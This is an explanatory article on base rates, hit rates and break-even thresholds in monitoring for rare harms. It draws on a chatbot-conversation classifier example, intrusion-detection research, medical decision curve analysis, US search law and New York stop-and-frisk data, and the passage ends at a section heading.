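# Flag volume and hit rate in monitoring for rare harms

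## How do flag volume, hit rate and base rate fit together?

A monitor for rare harm examines many cases and flags a few for attention. Tax authorities, police forces and network administrators have run such monitors for decades, and companies that offer AI chatbots now run them over their users' conversations. Even an accurate monitor flags mostly harmless cases, because harmless cases are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few harmful ones. Statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy.

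### One day of monitoring

Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day, and in ten of them a user is planning to hurt someone. The company runs a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, over every conversation. It flags 90% of the harmful conversations and 0.1% of the harmless ones. These are invented round numbers, and they give the following day:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
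|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 10,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,989,990 | 9,989,991 |
| All | 10 | 9,999,990 | 10,000,000 |

A *flag* is the monitor's decision to single out a case for a response, such as review, refusal, a stop or a report. The *flag volume* is the number of cases flagged in a given period, here 10,009 a day. A *hit* is a flagged case that turns out to be the harm sought, and a *miss* is a harmful case that the monitor does not flag. The day's 10,009 flags consist of nine hits and 10,000 false alarms, and there is one miss.

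The *base rate* is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful (ten in 10 million, or one in a million). The *detection rate*, called recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate in other fields, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags (nine out of ten). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (10,000 out of 9,999,990). The *hit rate*, also called precision or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (9 out of 10,009, or about 0.09%, from the top row of the table).

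People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the false positive rate is one in a thousand harmless conversations, but about 999 in a thousand flags are wrong. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found research papers that use "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate, for the share of flags that are wrong, and even for the share of attacks missed. The meaning of "detection rate" varied too, and one survey compared detection rates from three papers that each calculated them differently.

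*Escalation* means passing a flagged case to a more careful and more expensive check. Harm is far more common among the cases that reach this check than in the original stream. A *referral* is a company's report of a user to the police on its own initiative. *Deterrence* is harm that people refrain from doing because they expect to be caught. Deterred harm does not appear anywhere in the table, and a monitor that deters well lowers the base rate, which in turn lowers its own hit rate.

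### Bayes' rule

The hit rate follows from the other three rates. Multiply the number of cases by the base rate to get the harmful ones, and multiply those by the detection rate to get the hits. The remaining cases, multiplied by the false positive rate, are the false alarms. Dividing the hits by all flags cancels the number of cases, and what remains is Bayes' rule:

hit rate = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

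Since the number of cases drops out, a company with a tenth of the traffic would have a tenth of the flags and the same hit rate. Changing the other inputs one at a time shows which of them matter:

| | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% (1 in 1,112) |
| Perfect detection | 10 | 10,000 | 0.10% (1 in 1,001) |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.89% (1 in 112) |
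| 100 harmful conversations | 90 | 10,000 | 0.89% (1 in 112) |

Perfect detection would raise the number of hits from nine to ten, which barely changes the hit rate when there are 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises the hit rate almost tenfold (not quite, because the total number of flags also includes the nine hits). For half of all flags to be hits, the false positive rate would have to be about as low as the base rate times the detection rate, here roughly one in 1.1 million.

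Writing the same formula in terms of odds shows why a flag can be informative even when the hit rate is poor. The number of hits per false alarm equals the odds of harm before the flag, multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. That ratio is 900 in the example, so a flag raises the probability of harm from one in a million to about one in 1,100. This is a large increase, but almost every flagged user is still innocent.

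Flag volume depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. If no user planned any harm, the classifier would still flag 10,000 conversations a day, and if the number of harmful ones doubled, the total would rise only from 10,009 to 10,018. A company therefore cannot estimate the amount of harm from the number of flags. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024) similarly calculates that, when private messages are scanned for child sexual exploitation, an error rate of 0.01% over a billion messages means 100,000 extra alerts for human moderators.

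A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to achieve. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector of harmful prompts that wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 1.4% of benign prompts on average, depending on the underlying language model. The rate was between about 3% and 6% on one collection of general instructions, and zero on programming and school mathematics problems. A detector's false positive rate can therefore change when the mix of harmless traffic changes.

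Test sets distort the hit rate more directly, because their builders usually include a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic contains. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) describe a detector that looks excellent, with 99% detection and 1% false positives, but raises 100 false alarms for every 99 hits when there is one attack for every hundred harmless cases. They recommend reporting hit rate and detection rate together, but add that both can mislead when the test data inflates the share of attacks.

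Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, reports testing a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations, about half of them harmful. A software company commissioned the study. On the English cases, the service flagged 88.6% of the harmful ones and 1.3% of the harmless ones. Its hit rate on the test set was above 95% in each of six harm categories. When 1% of messages are harmful, his cautious lower bounds for the hit rate range from 8% to 20%. At the chatbot's base rate of one in a million, the flag rates measured on the English cases would produce about 130,000 false alarms and nine hits a day.

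In three of those categories, the service flagged none of the harmless English messages. Each category had only a little over a hundred such messages, so the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends up to 3.2%. To support a claim that the rate is 0.1% or lower, a tester would need several thousand harmless cases with no flags.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

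Computer security researchers have studied this problem in intrusion detection systems, which are software that reads logs or network traffic and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit these systems more than failures to recognise attacks do. He extended the argument a year later in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

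Axelsson imagined a small Unix installation, with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, that produces about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Equivalently, there are 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of them are intrusions. One security officer, who also has other duties, handles the alarms.

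With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the officer sees about one false alarm a day, and 66% of alarms are real. If the system detects only 70% of intrusions, the hit rate falls to 58%. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and the hit rate is about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson granted that one person could in theory investigate 100 alarms, but he thought the officer would stop caring long before that. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. He took these studies to show that most operators lose faith in an alarm once half of its signals are false.

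Axelsson then compared published test results with his requirement (70% detection, 1 false positive in 100,000). Several systems had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be genuine. The worst of these were the anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual. A few systems came close to the requirement, including the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation made its entrants look better than they were, because the attacks changed between training and testing while the harmless background traffic apparently did not. He concluded that nobody had yet shown whether intrusion detection could meet the standard.

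### Which assumptions carry the argument

Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, and the base rate is the most open to question. If the false positive rate stays at 1 in 1,000 and detection stays perfect, an increase from two intrusions a day to 20 raises the hit rate from 2% to 17%. With 200 a day, it is 67%. He did not expect a higher base rate to solve the problem, because an installation where a third of all activity was hostile would have more serious problems than false alarms, and faster computers produce more harmless records every year.

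The base rate also depends on what counts as a hit. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a working security operations centre, the office where analysts review an organisation's alarms. According to the summary of their results in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, and attempts that compromised nothing made up 27%. Another 49% came from rules that had correctly matched activity with a legitimate business reason. The centre's hit rate is therefore one in 10,000 if only successful attacks count as hits, and more than one in four if attempts count too.

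The unit of counting matters as much. Erbacher took a network that received 2.5 terabytes a day and assumed a tool that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, the small units in which networks send data. That comes to about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At 12 alarms per analyst per hour, the network would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. Erbacher notes that the problem eases when a tool classifies whole sessions instead of packets.

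Grouping alarms by incident after they are raised changes the unit being counted, which can raise or lower the hit rate. Suppose Axelsson's 100 daily false alarms all come from five misconfigured programs. Grouping them by cause leaves five false items and two real intrusions, so the hit rate rises from 2 in 102 to 2 in 7. But if each intrusion sets off ten alarms and the 100 false alarms are unrelated, grouping lowers the hit rate from 20 in 120 to 2 in 102. The officer has less to read in both cases, but the hit rate improves only when false alarms cluster more than real ones.

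Grouping can combine hundreds of related alerts into one incident, according to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026). *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) points out that the groups will probably mix genuine alerts with false ones. *GraphWeaver* (2024), which describes a grouping system built with Microsoft's threat researchers, warns of "black hole" incidents, in which a noisy detector links so many unrelated alerts that the important ones are hidden. As one safeguard, the system groups a detector's alerts with those of other detectors only if that detector produces fewer than 20 alerts a day and under 6% of the total.

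Related alerts can also improve the judgement of each alert. Axelsson's model leaves this out because it uses one fixed false positive rate per event. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) scored alerts partly by what else had happened on the same machine around the same time, such as whether several different rules had fired. Analysts would then work down the ranked list until they ran out of time. Across eight datasets, a randomly chosen true alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, against 72% when alerts were ranked only by the rule's severity label. Most of the data came from test networks. The measure also does not depend on the base rate, so a score of 92% is compatible with almost any hit rate.

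### Moving the threshold

Most monitors compute a score for each case, and someone has to choose the *threshold*, the level of suspicion that triggers a given response. One monitor may have several thresholds, such as a low one for keeping a record and a higher one for calling a moderator. Lowering a threshold turns some misses into hits but also some harmless cases into false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

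The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated this trade-off for lie-detector tests of government staff, using an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The table below applies the ratios in the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, an appendix to the same study, to that workforce. It compares two tests by an accuracy index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test.

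| Spies caught, of 10 | Innocent staff flagged, accuracy 0.90 | Hit rate, accuracy 0.90 | Innocent staff flagged, accuracy 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 in 21 | 208 |
| 5 | 350 | 1 in 71 | 1,160 |
| 8 | 1,664 | 1 in 209 | 3,616 |

The figures come from the simplest common statistical model. The Council asked readers not to take them literally, though it expected the orders of magnitude to hold. It also thought an accuracy of 0.90 was highly unlikely for polygraph screening in the field.

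In the column for the better test, each step down catches three more spies, but the step from two to five flags 310 more innocent people and the step from five to eight flags another 1,314. The *marginal hit rate* is the share of hits among the extra cases flagged when a monitor is widened, and for the second step it is about 1 in 440. The overall hit rate at that setting, 1 in 209, is about twice as high because it includes the cases already flagged at narrower settings, where hits are more frequent. Anyone deciding whether to widen a monitor needs the marginal hit rate and a view of how much harm each kind of error does.

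A more accurate test can flag fewer innocent people without catching fewer spies. When each test is set to catch eight spies, the weaker one flags 3,616 innocent employees and the stronger one flags 1,664. A more accurate test can also catch more spies without flagging more innocent people. In the same model, when each test flags about 1,160 innocent people, the weaker one catches five spies and the stronger one catches about seven. Even so, the base rate affects the hit rate more than accuracy does over the range the Council examined. If the weaker test is set to catch half of the guilty and is given to criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of those who fail are guilty. If it is given at the same setting to employees, one in a thousand of whom is a spy, only 0.4% of those who fail are spies.

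A monitor may miss too much because its threshold is too high or because its detector is poor. In Tuzhykov's test, the service's risk score perfectly separated harmful from harmless English messages about gambling, but its rule for recommending action missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them without extra false alarms, at least on those synthetic cases. By contrast, *YouthSafe* (2025) reports that existing safety filters for language models missed much of the risk in conversations with young people and scored poorly on a measure that covers the whole range of thresholds. Lowering the threshold on those filters would catch more of the risk but raise more false alarms. Only a better detector could reduce both misses and false alarms.

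## When is a monitor with few hits worth running?

The classifier in the chatbot example flags about 1,100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A company might accept that ratio if a flag only led a moderator to spend a minute reading, but reject it if every flag closed an account. The *break-even hit rate* of a response is the hit rate at which its expected benefits equal its expected downsides. A monitor with few hits is worth running if its hit rate exceeds the break-even rate of some response by enough to cover the cost of running the monitor too.

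### Deriving the break-even hit rate

Let p be the probability that a flagged case is harmful. For a batch of flags that all receive the same response, p is the hit rate of the batch. Let B be the benefit of acting on a harmful case and C the cost of acting on a harmless one. Acting brings a benefit of B with probability p and a cost of C with probability 1 − p, so it does more good than harm on average when

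p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Each hit has to make up for the false alarms that come with it, so a monitor can raise at most B ÷ C false alarms per hit and still break even. If B is 99 times as large as C, the limit is 99 false alarms per hit, which is a hit rate of 1 in 100.

B counts only the harm that the response prevents, minus any downsides of the response in that case. Acting on a correct flag prevents nothing if the user would never have carried out their plan, or if they carry it out anyway after the company closes their account. If B is zero, the formula gives a break-even hit rate of 100%, which no monitor can exceed.

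*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. For a patient whose risk is 10%, the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the break-even point. If the drug cut the risk of a heart attack by a fifth, the break-even point would be 5%. When a response does the same expected harm in every case, as here, the formula simplifies to that harm divided by the harm the response prevents in a harmful case.

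Responding to an attack may not be worthwhile even with a perfect detector. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025, first submitted to a journal in 2010) models a defender who chooses when to respond to an attack on a computer system, and leaves imperfect detectors to an extension. Depending on how well the responses work, the running cost of constant countermeasures can exceed the total risk from occasional security failures.

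### One set of flags, two responses

Suppose that each harmful conversation in the chatbot example causes an expected $200,000 of harm, after allowing for plans that come to nothing. Banning the user prevents 5% of that harm, or $10,000, because most determined people find another way. Banning a harmless user does $200 of damage. Having a moderator review a flagged conversation costs $5, and we assume for now that moderators make no mistakes. All these figures are invented.

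| Response to the day's 10,009 flags | Harm prevented | Cost | Break-even hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review each one, then ban the users confirmed as harmful | $90,000 | $50,045 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| Ban every flagged user without review | $90,000 | $2,000,000 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 1,112 |

The flags that justify a review fall far short of justifying a ban. A monitor therefore needs a low threshold for sending a conversation to a moderator and a much higher one for closing an account.

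Mistakes by moderators raise the cost of reviewing. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless conversations as harmful, the company bans 100 innocent users a day and loses $20,000, about half of its gain. If they wrongly confirm 2%, the gain disappears. Nine of the 209 users banned each day would then be harmful, or 4.3%. That is more than twice the break-even rate for a ban, but the company still gains nothing because the net benefit of the bans only covers the cost of the 10,009 reviews.

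A hit rate above break-even means that a response is better than doing nothing, but a cheaper response may be better still. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring flags include five of the harmful users. Banning all 100 immediately would prevent $50,000 of harm, but banning the other 95 users would cost $19,000. Reviewing the flags first would cost $500 and avoid that $19,000 if moderators are accurate. Immediate bans are therefore better only if the delay for review would allow more than $18,500 of harm.

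Thresholds set this way also assume that the monitor's score is a true probability. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every patient's predicted cancer risk by ten. The ranking of patients stays the same, but a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4% and declines a biopsy he needs. A classifier built on data in which half the conversations are harmful instead overstates the risk when harm is rarer. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a score of 90% that was accurate for the original data corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 111,000.

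### Widening the monitor

Suppose the company lowers the threshold for review and receives 6,001 more flags a day, one of which is the harmful conversation it had been missing. The overall hit rate falls to 10 in 16,010, or 1 in 1,601, which is still better than the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000. But the hit rate among the added flags is only 1 in 6,001. The company spends another $30,005 a day on reviews to prevent another $10,000 of harm, and its daily gain falls from about $40,000 to about $20,000.

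The wider monitor still does more good than harm, but the original did twice as much good. A manager who looked only at the overall hit rate would miss this difference. The company should lower the threshold only as long as the hit rate among the added flags is above the break-even rate.

By the same reasoning, part of a monitor can be worth using even if the monitor as a whole is not. Banning all 10,009 flagged users would do far more harm than good, but banning only the top 100 would do more good than harm. Whatever a monitor's overall hit rate, some of its flags may be worth having and others not.

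### Comparing monitors by net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for comparing medical tests by the consequences of using them. It combines hits and false alarms into one number, the *net benefit*:

net benefit = (hits ÷ n) − (false alarms ÷ n) × pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of cases examined, and pₜ is the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. If pₜ equals the break-even rate C ÷ (B + C), then pₜ ÷ (1 − pₜ) equals C ÷ B. The formula therefore weights each false alarm by its harm relative to the benefit of a hit, and the result is in hits per case examined. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven sick patients in every hundred with no false alarms.

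Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with men whose blood test suggests a risk of prostate cancer. In their invented data, 10% of the men have a high-grade cancer, and a second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, the second test flags 40 with the cancer and 90 without it. A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10% and so considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For this doctor, the net benefit per 1,000 men is 40 − 90 ÷ 9, or 30 cancers, with the test and 100 − 900 ÷ 9, or zero, if everyone has a biopsy. For a doctor willing to perform 20 biopsies per cancer, the threshold is 5%, and the net benefit is about 35 with the test and about 53 without it, so this doctor should biopsy everyone.

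Suppose the chatbot company can choose between the original classifier, with nine hits and 10,000 false alarms a day, and a stricter one, with six hits and 1,000 false alarms a day. The table compares the net benefit, in hits per day, of using each classifier, responding to every conversation, and responding to none.

| False alarms that one hit is worth | Original classifier | Stricter classifier | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
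|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 5.9 | −990 | 0 |
| 2,000 (about right for the review) | 4.0 | 5.5 | −4,990 | 0 |
| 50 (the ban) | −191 | −14 | −199,990 | 0 |

The best choice is different in each row. The original classifier finds three more harmful users than the stricter one but raises 9,000 more false alarms, so it is better only if a hit is worth more than 3,000 false alarms. If a hit is worth less than about 167 false alarms, even the stricter classifier does more harm than good. Flagging everything would beat the original classifier only if one more hit were worth almost 10 million false alarms. That option was sensible for some of the prostate patients, but for a harm this rare, the realistic alternative to a monitor is not having one.

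*Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out that a perfect monitor has a net benefit equal to the base rate. In the example, that is ten hits a day, worth about $100,000, which is the most the company should spend on detection each day. Deterrence could raise this limit, because it prevents harm without producing hits.

The formula also leaves out the harm of examining people whom the monitor never flags. Vickers and colleagues describe subtracting a *test harm* from the net benefit to account for this. The test harm is one divided by the largest number of people the decision-maker would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the company would scan at most 5 million private conversations to find one harmful user, it should subtract two hits a day from each classifier's score. If it would scan at most a million, it should subtract ten, and even a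 perfect monitor would not be worth running.

### Waiting for more signals

The calculations so far treat each flag as a single decision, but a user who triggers one flag will often return and provide more evidence. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008) modelled this for intrusion detection in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. They proposed *waiting-time policies*, which set how long to wait after an alarm before acting, as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. They calculated the best waiting time by dynamic programming, which chooses each action by its immediate cost and the later costs it leads to.

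In the chatbot example, a company can settle most cases by waiting for one more conversation after a flag, although waiting gives a harmful user more time. The example assumes that one user in a million is planning harm, and that the classifier flags 90% of that user's conversations and 0.1% of everyone else's. After one flag, the probability that a user is harmful is 1 in 1,112. If the next conversation is also flagged, the probability rises to about 45%, far above the 2% needed for a ban. If it isn't, the probability falls to about 1 in 11,000.

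This works so well only because, in the example, a harmless user's false alarms are unrelated to one another. But a crime novelist may trigger the classifier every day for the same innocent reason. If half of the harmless users with one flag also receive a second, the second flag raises the probability of harm only to about 0.16%, which still doesn't justify a ban.

Many organisations use a simpler rule and act after a fixed number of alarms, which Ögüt and colleagues call an m-strike policy. This can penalise people for heavy use. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a harmless user who holds 3,000 conversations gets three flags on average, so a three-strike rule without a time limit would eventually catch most heavy users.

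The optimal waiting policy is hard to implement, so Ögüt and colleagues also derived a *myopic* policy, which considers only the near-term cost. In their simulations it behaved much like the optimal policy and performed better than m-strike policies and a policy based on Bayes' rule. The size of the advantage in a real network depends on whether hackers and ordinary users behave as the model assumes. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) extends the approach by also adjusting the detector's settings, and reports significantly lower costs than with fixed settings.

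*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies* (2021) treats a related choice as an *optimal stopping problem*, in which a defender watches a stream of measurements and decides when to block access to a network. The best policy is again to act once the evidence so far passes a threshold. The threshold for a drastic response should usually be higher than the simple break-even rate if waiting does little harm, because acting at once gives up the chance to learn that the user is harmless.

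### Can anyone price the harms?

All of these methods require someone to compare a prevented harm with a false alarm. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, traces net benefit to a formula by Peirce that weighs the profit from correct positive predictions against the loss from false ones. It adds that in most applications nobody can measure this profit or loss.

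Defenders of net benefit analysis reply that it needs only the ratio between the value of catching a case and the harm of a false alarm. A doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has supplied that ratio without putting a price on a life. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests finding the ratio by asking about common medical practice, or plotting the results for a range of ratios. A company that bans users when it is 5% sure of harm is acting as if one correct ban were worth 19 wrongful ones, even if nobody chose that ratio.

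This reply is convincing when the same option is best at every ratio that reasonable people would defend. This is often not the case for rare and extreme harms. In the example, banning all flagged users is worthwhile only if a correct ban is worth more than $222,000. The expected harm is $200,000, so the policy would fail even if bans always worked. But someone who put the expected harm at $10 million would value a ban that prevents 5% of it at $500,000, and would close all 10,009 accounts. The arithmetic doesn't determine which estimate of the harm is right, but it does show how large the harm must be to justify the policy. The share of the harm that a ban prevents matters just as much, and is often easier to study.

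### Costs to people who gain nothing

In the biopsy example, the man who risks an unnecessary biopsy is the same man who might have cancer, and his own wishes help set the threshold. In monitoring, false alarms usually harm innocent users, while the benefit goes to potential victims, some of whom have never used the chatbot. A wrongly banned user can agree that monitoring does more good than harm overall and still ask why he should be harmed for other people's benefit.

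One answer is that anyone could be a victim of the harm or be flagged by mistake, so a monitor that does more good than harm overall may improve everyone's prospects before anyone knows who will be affected. This requires false alarms to fall on people more or less evenly. If a chatbot has 5 million users, 10,000 false alarms a day would reach each of them about once every 500 days. If the same alarms all fall on 50,000 people, each of them is flagged about once every five days. That may matter little when a flag leads only to a review that the user never notices. If it leads to a one-day suspension, those 50,000 people lose a fifth of their access to the service, and they can hardly have expected to benefit from the monitor.

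The company can include some of this in the calculation by assigning a higher C to people it has already flagged wrongly. It can also reduce the burden itself with reversible responses, quick appeals and compensation. These steps weaken the objection but do not remove it, because adding up burdens and benefits treats a burden on one person as fully offset by a gain to another. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question that a better estimate of C would not answer.

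### When the law requires individual suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The leading case on brief police stops is the US Supreme Court's *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In Cleveland in 1963, detective Martin McFadden watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. They also talked with a third man. McFadden suspected they were planning a robbery, so he approached the three men, asked their names and patted them down. He found revolvers on two of them.

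The Court upheld the search, although McFadden had less evidence than he would have needed for an arrest. It reasoned partly by weighing the need for a search against the intrusion, which it described as serious even when brief. But it required the officer to point to "specific and articulable facts" and ruled out acting on a hunch. Judges must assess the facts as they stood at the moment of the search, so finding a gun does not make a baseless search lawful. Justice Douglas dissented because he thought police should need probable cause, the stricter standard for an arrest, before they search anyone.

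*Terry* therefore resembles the break-even approach in allowing a milder response on weaker evidence, but it also requires a minimum level of suspicion, however favourable the total. In the formula, a more dangerous harm raises B and so lowers the required probability. But later law makes no exception to the suspicion requirement for firearms, according to Justia's *Detention Short of Arrest*, and an uncorroborated anonymous tip is not enough for a stop.

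The Court allows some stops without individual suspicion, and the hit rate does not decide which. *Michigan v. Sitz* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1990) concerned a sobriety checkpoint where police had stopped 126 vehicles for an average of 25 seconds and arrested two drivers for drunk driving. The Court accepted this arrest rate of about 1.5% as sufficient, according to a summary by the Office of Justice Programs. *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2000) concerned drug checkpoints where police had stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 motorists. The hit rate was about 9% counting all arrests and just under 5% counting only drug arrests. The Court ruled these checkpoints unconstitutional because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. According to Oyez, three dissenting justices would have asked whether the checkpoints served a significant state interest with minimal intrusion,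 a test much closer to cost-benefit reasoning.

Someone who judges police stops only by their total benefits and harms can still have a reason to require suspicion. The officer who wants to make a stop is usually also the person who estimates its benefit, and may overestimate it in good faith. The Court warned in *Terry* that if good faith were enough, people would be secure "only in the discretion of the police". Requiring facts that a judge can check limits the harm from such errors, although it also prevents some stops that would have done more good than harm.

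The Fourth Amendment restrains government and generally does not apply to a company that reviews its users' conversations on its own initiative. A company could still adopt a similar rule and require a moderator to identify the specific statements that justify a ban. A classifier's flag would rarely be enough by itself under such a rule. The flag is based on what the individual user wrote, but a flagged user in the example is still more than 99.9% likely to be harmless.

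## Could New York police have found the same weapons with fewer stops?

New York City's police recorded about five million street stops between 2002 and 2013 under a policy called stop, question and frisk. An officer could stop and question a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion of a crime, the standard from *Terry v. Ohio*. To frisk someone (pat down their outer clothing), the officer also needed a reason to think they were armed. The police department increasingly defended the policy as a way to take guns off the streets. Because officers filled in a form for each stop, researchers can treat each stop as a flag and check whether it was a hit.

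### Stops and guns from 2002 to 2013

The yearly counts below all derive from the police department's own database. They come from *Stop, Question, and Frisk Policing Practices in New York City* (Jones-Brown, Stoudt and colleagues, 2013) and from the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), which sued the police over the stops. The NYCLU's figures are in *Stop-and-Frisk During the Bloomberg Administration (2002-2013)* (2014) and, for 2013, in its yearly briefing, *Stop-and-Frisk 2013* (Dunn, 2014).

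| Year | Stops | Share ending in arrest or summons | Knives and other weapons | Guns | Stops per gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 97,296 | – | – | – | – |
| 2003 | 160,851 | 12.7% | 2,244 | 633 | 254 |
| 2004 | 313,523 | 11.0% | 3,744 | 745 | 421 |
| 2005 | 398,191 | 11.5% | 3,924 | 676 | 589 |
| 2006 | 506,491 | 9.7% | 1,120 | 700 | 724 |
| 2007 | 472,096 | 13.0% | 1,994 | 687 | 687 |
| 2008 | 540,302 | 12.2% | 6,130 | 840 | 643 |
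| 2009 | 581,168 | 12.1% | 6,850 | 762 | 763 |
| 2010 | 601,285 | 13.7% | 7,196 | 790 | 761 |
| 2011 | 685,724 | 11.7% | 7,444 | 819 | 837 |
| 2012 | 532,911 | 11.2% | 6,027 | 729 | 731 |
| 2013 | 191,851 | 11.6% | – | 397 | 483 |

Stops rose sevenfold between 2002 and 2011 and then fell by 72% in two years. From 2003 to 2012, police found between 633 and 840 guns a year, although the number of stops varied by a factor of more than four. The low counts of knives and other weapons in 2006 and 2007 may reflect a recording problem, because finds of guns and drugs did not drop in those years.

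Officers frisked about 2.6 million people between 2003 and 2013, or 52% of those they stopped. The number of frisks fell from 297,244 in 2012 to 111,639 in 2013. According to the NYCLU, officers found a weapon in 2% of frisks over the whole period and in 3.2% of frisks in 2013.

These hit rates are probably too high, because officers did not record every stop. Jones-Brown and colleagues cite one estimate that the forms covered about 70% of stops, and a senior police official told them the share might be only one in ten. If officers recorded 70% of stops but every gun they found, they made about 1,040 stops per gun in 2012, not 731.

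### What counts as a hit

The hit rate for the 532,911 stops in 2012 was 11% or 0.14%, depending on what the police were supposed to be looking for. The table shows the results.

| Definition of a hit | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest or summons | 59,754 | 11.2% |
| Arrest | 32,315 | 6.1% |
| Any weapon | about 6,750 | 1.3% |
| Gun | 729 | 0.14% |

The broadest definition includes many results that have nothing to do with violence. *Stop-and-Frisk 2012* (Dunn, 2013) found that marijuana possession was the most common reason for an arrest during a stop that year, accounting for 5,307 arrests, or about one in six. Anyone who defends the stops as a search for guns should therefore use the last row.

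The NYCLU calls people "innocent" if the stop ended without an arrest or summons. This is also imprecise, because an officer may catch someone in a minor offence and let them off with a warning, and a court may later dismiss the case against someone who was arrested.

### How many guns did the extra stops find?

To judge the policy's growth, it helps to know the hit rate of the added stops, which Dunn estimates by comparing 2012 with 2003. Police made 372,060 more stops in 2012 than in 2003 and found 96 more guns, or one extra gun for every 3,876 extra stops. In 2003, they found one gun for every 254 stops.

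The estimate depends heavily on which years one compares:

| Comparison | Change in stops | Change in guns | Stops per gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2012 | +372,060 | +96 | 3,876 |
| 2003 to 2008 | +379,451 | +207 | 1,833 |
| 2004 to 2012 | +219,388 | −16 | none |
| 2012 to 2013 | −341,060 | −332 | 1,027 |

In 2008, police made almost the same number of extra stops as in 2012 but found more than twice as many extra guns. They made over 200,000 more stops in 2012 than in 2004 but found fewer guns. When they cut stops in 2013, they found one fewer gun for about every 1,000 stops they cut. All of these figures are much worse than the 2003 average, so the added stops were probably less productive, but how much less is uncertain.

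None of these comparisons isolates the effect of making more stops. Between the two years, there may have been changes in how many people carried guns, where officers worked, or how carefully they filled in forms. Officers may also have replaced many of the earlier stops with different ones, so the 2012 stops can't be treated as the 2003 stops plus 372,060 weaker ones.

Deterrence complicates the comparison because it also lowers the hit rate. Jones-Brown and colleagues argue that if people had been leaving their guns at home, the number of guns found would have declined steadily, and it did not. But they do not account for the growth in stops. If police stop four times as many people and find the same number of guns, the share of people carrying a gun may well have fallen, or the added stops may have had weaker grounds. Gun counts alone cannot separate these explanations, and other evidence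 is needed to determine whether stops reduce crime.

### Ranking stops by their chance of success

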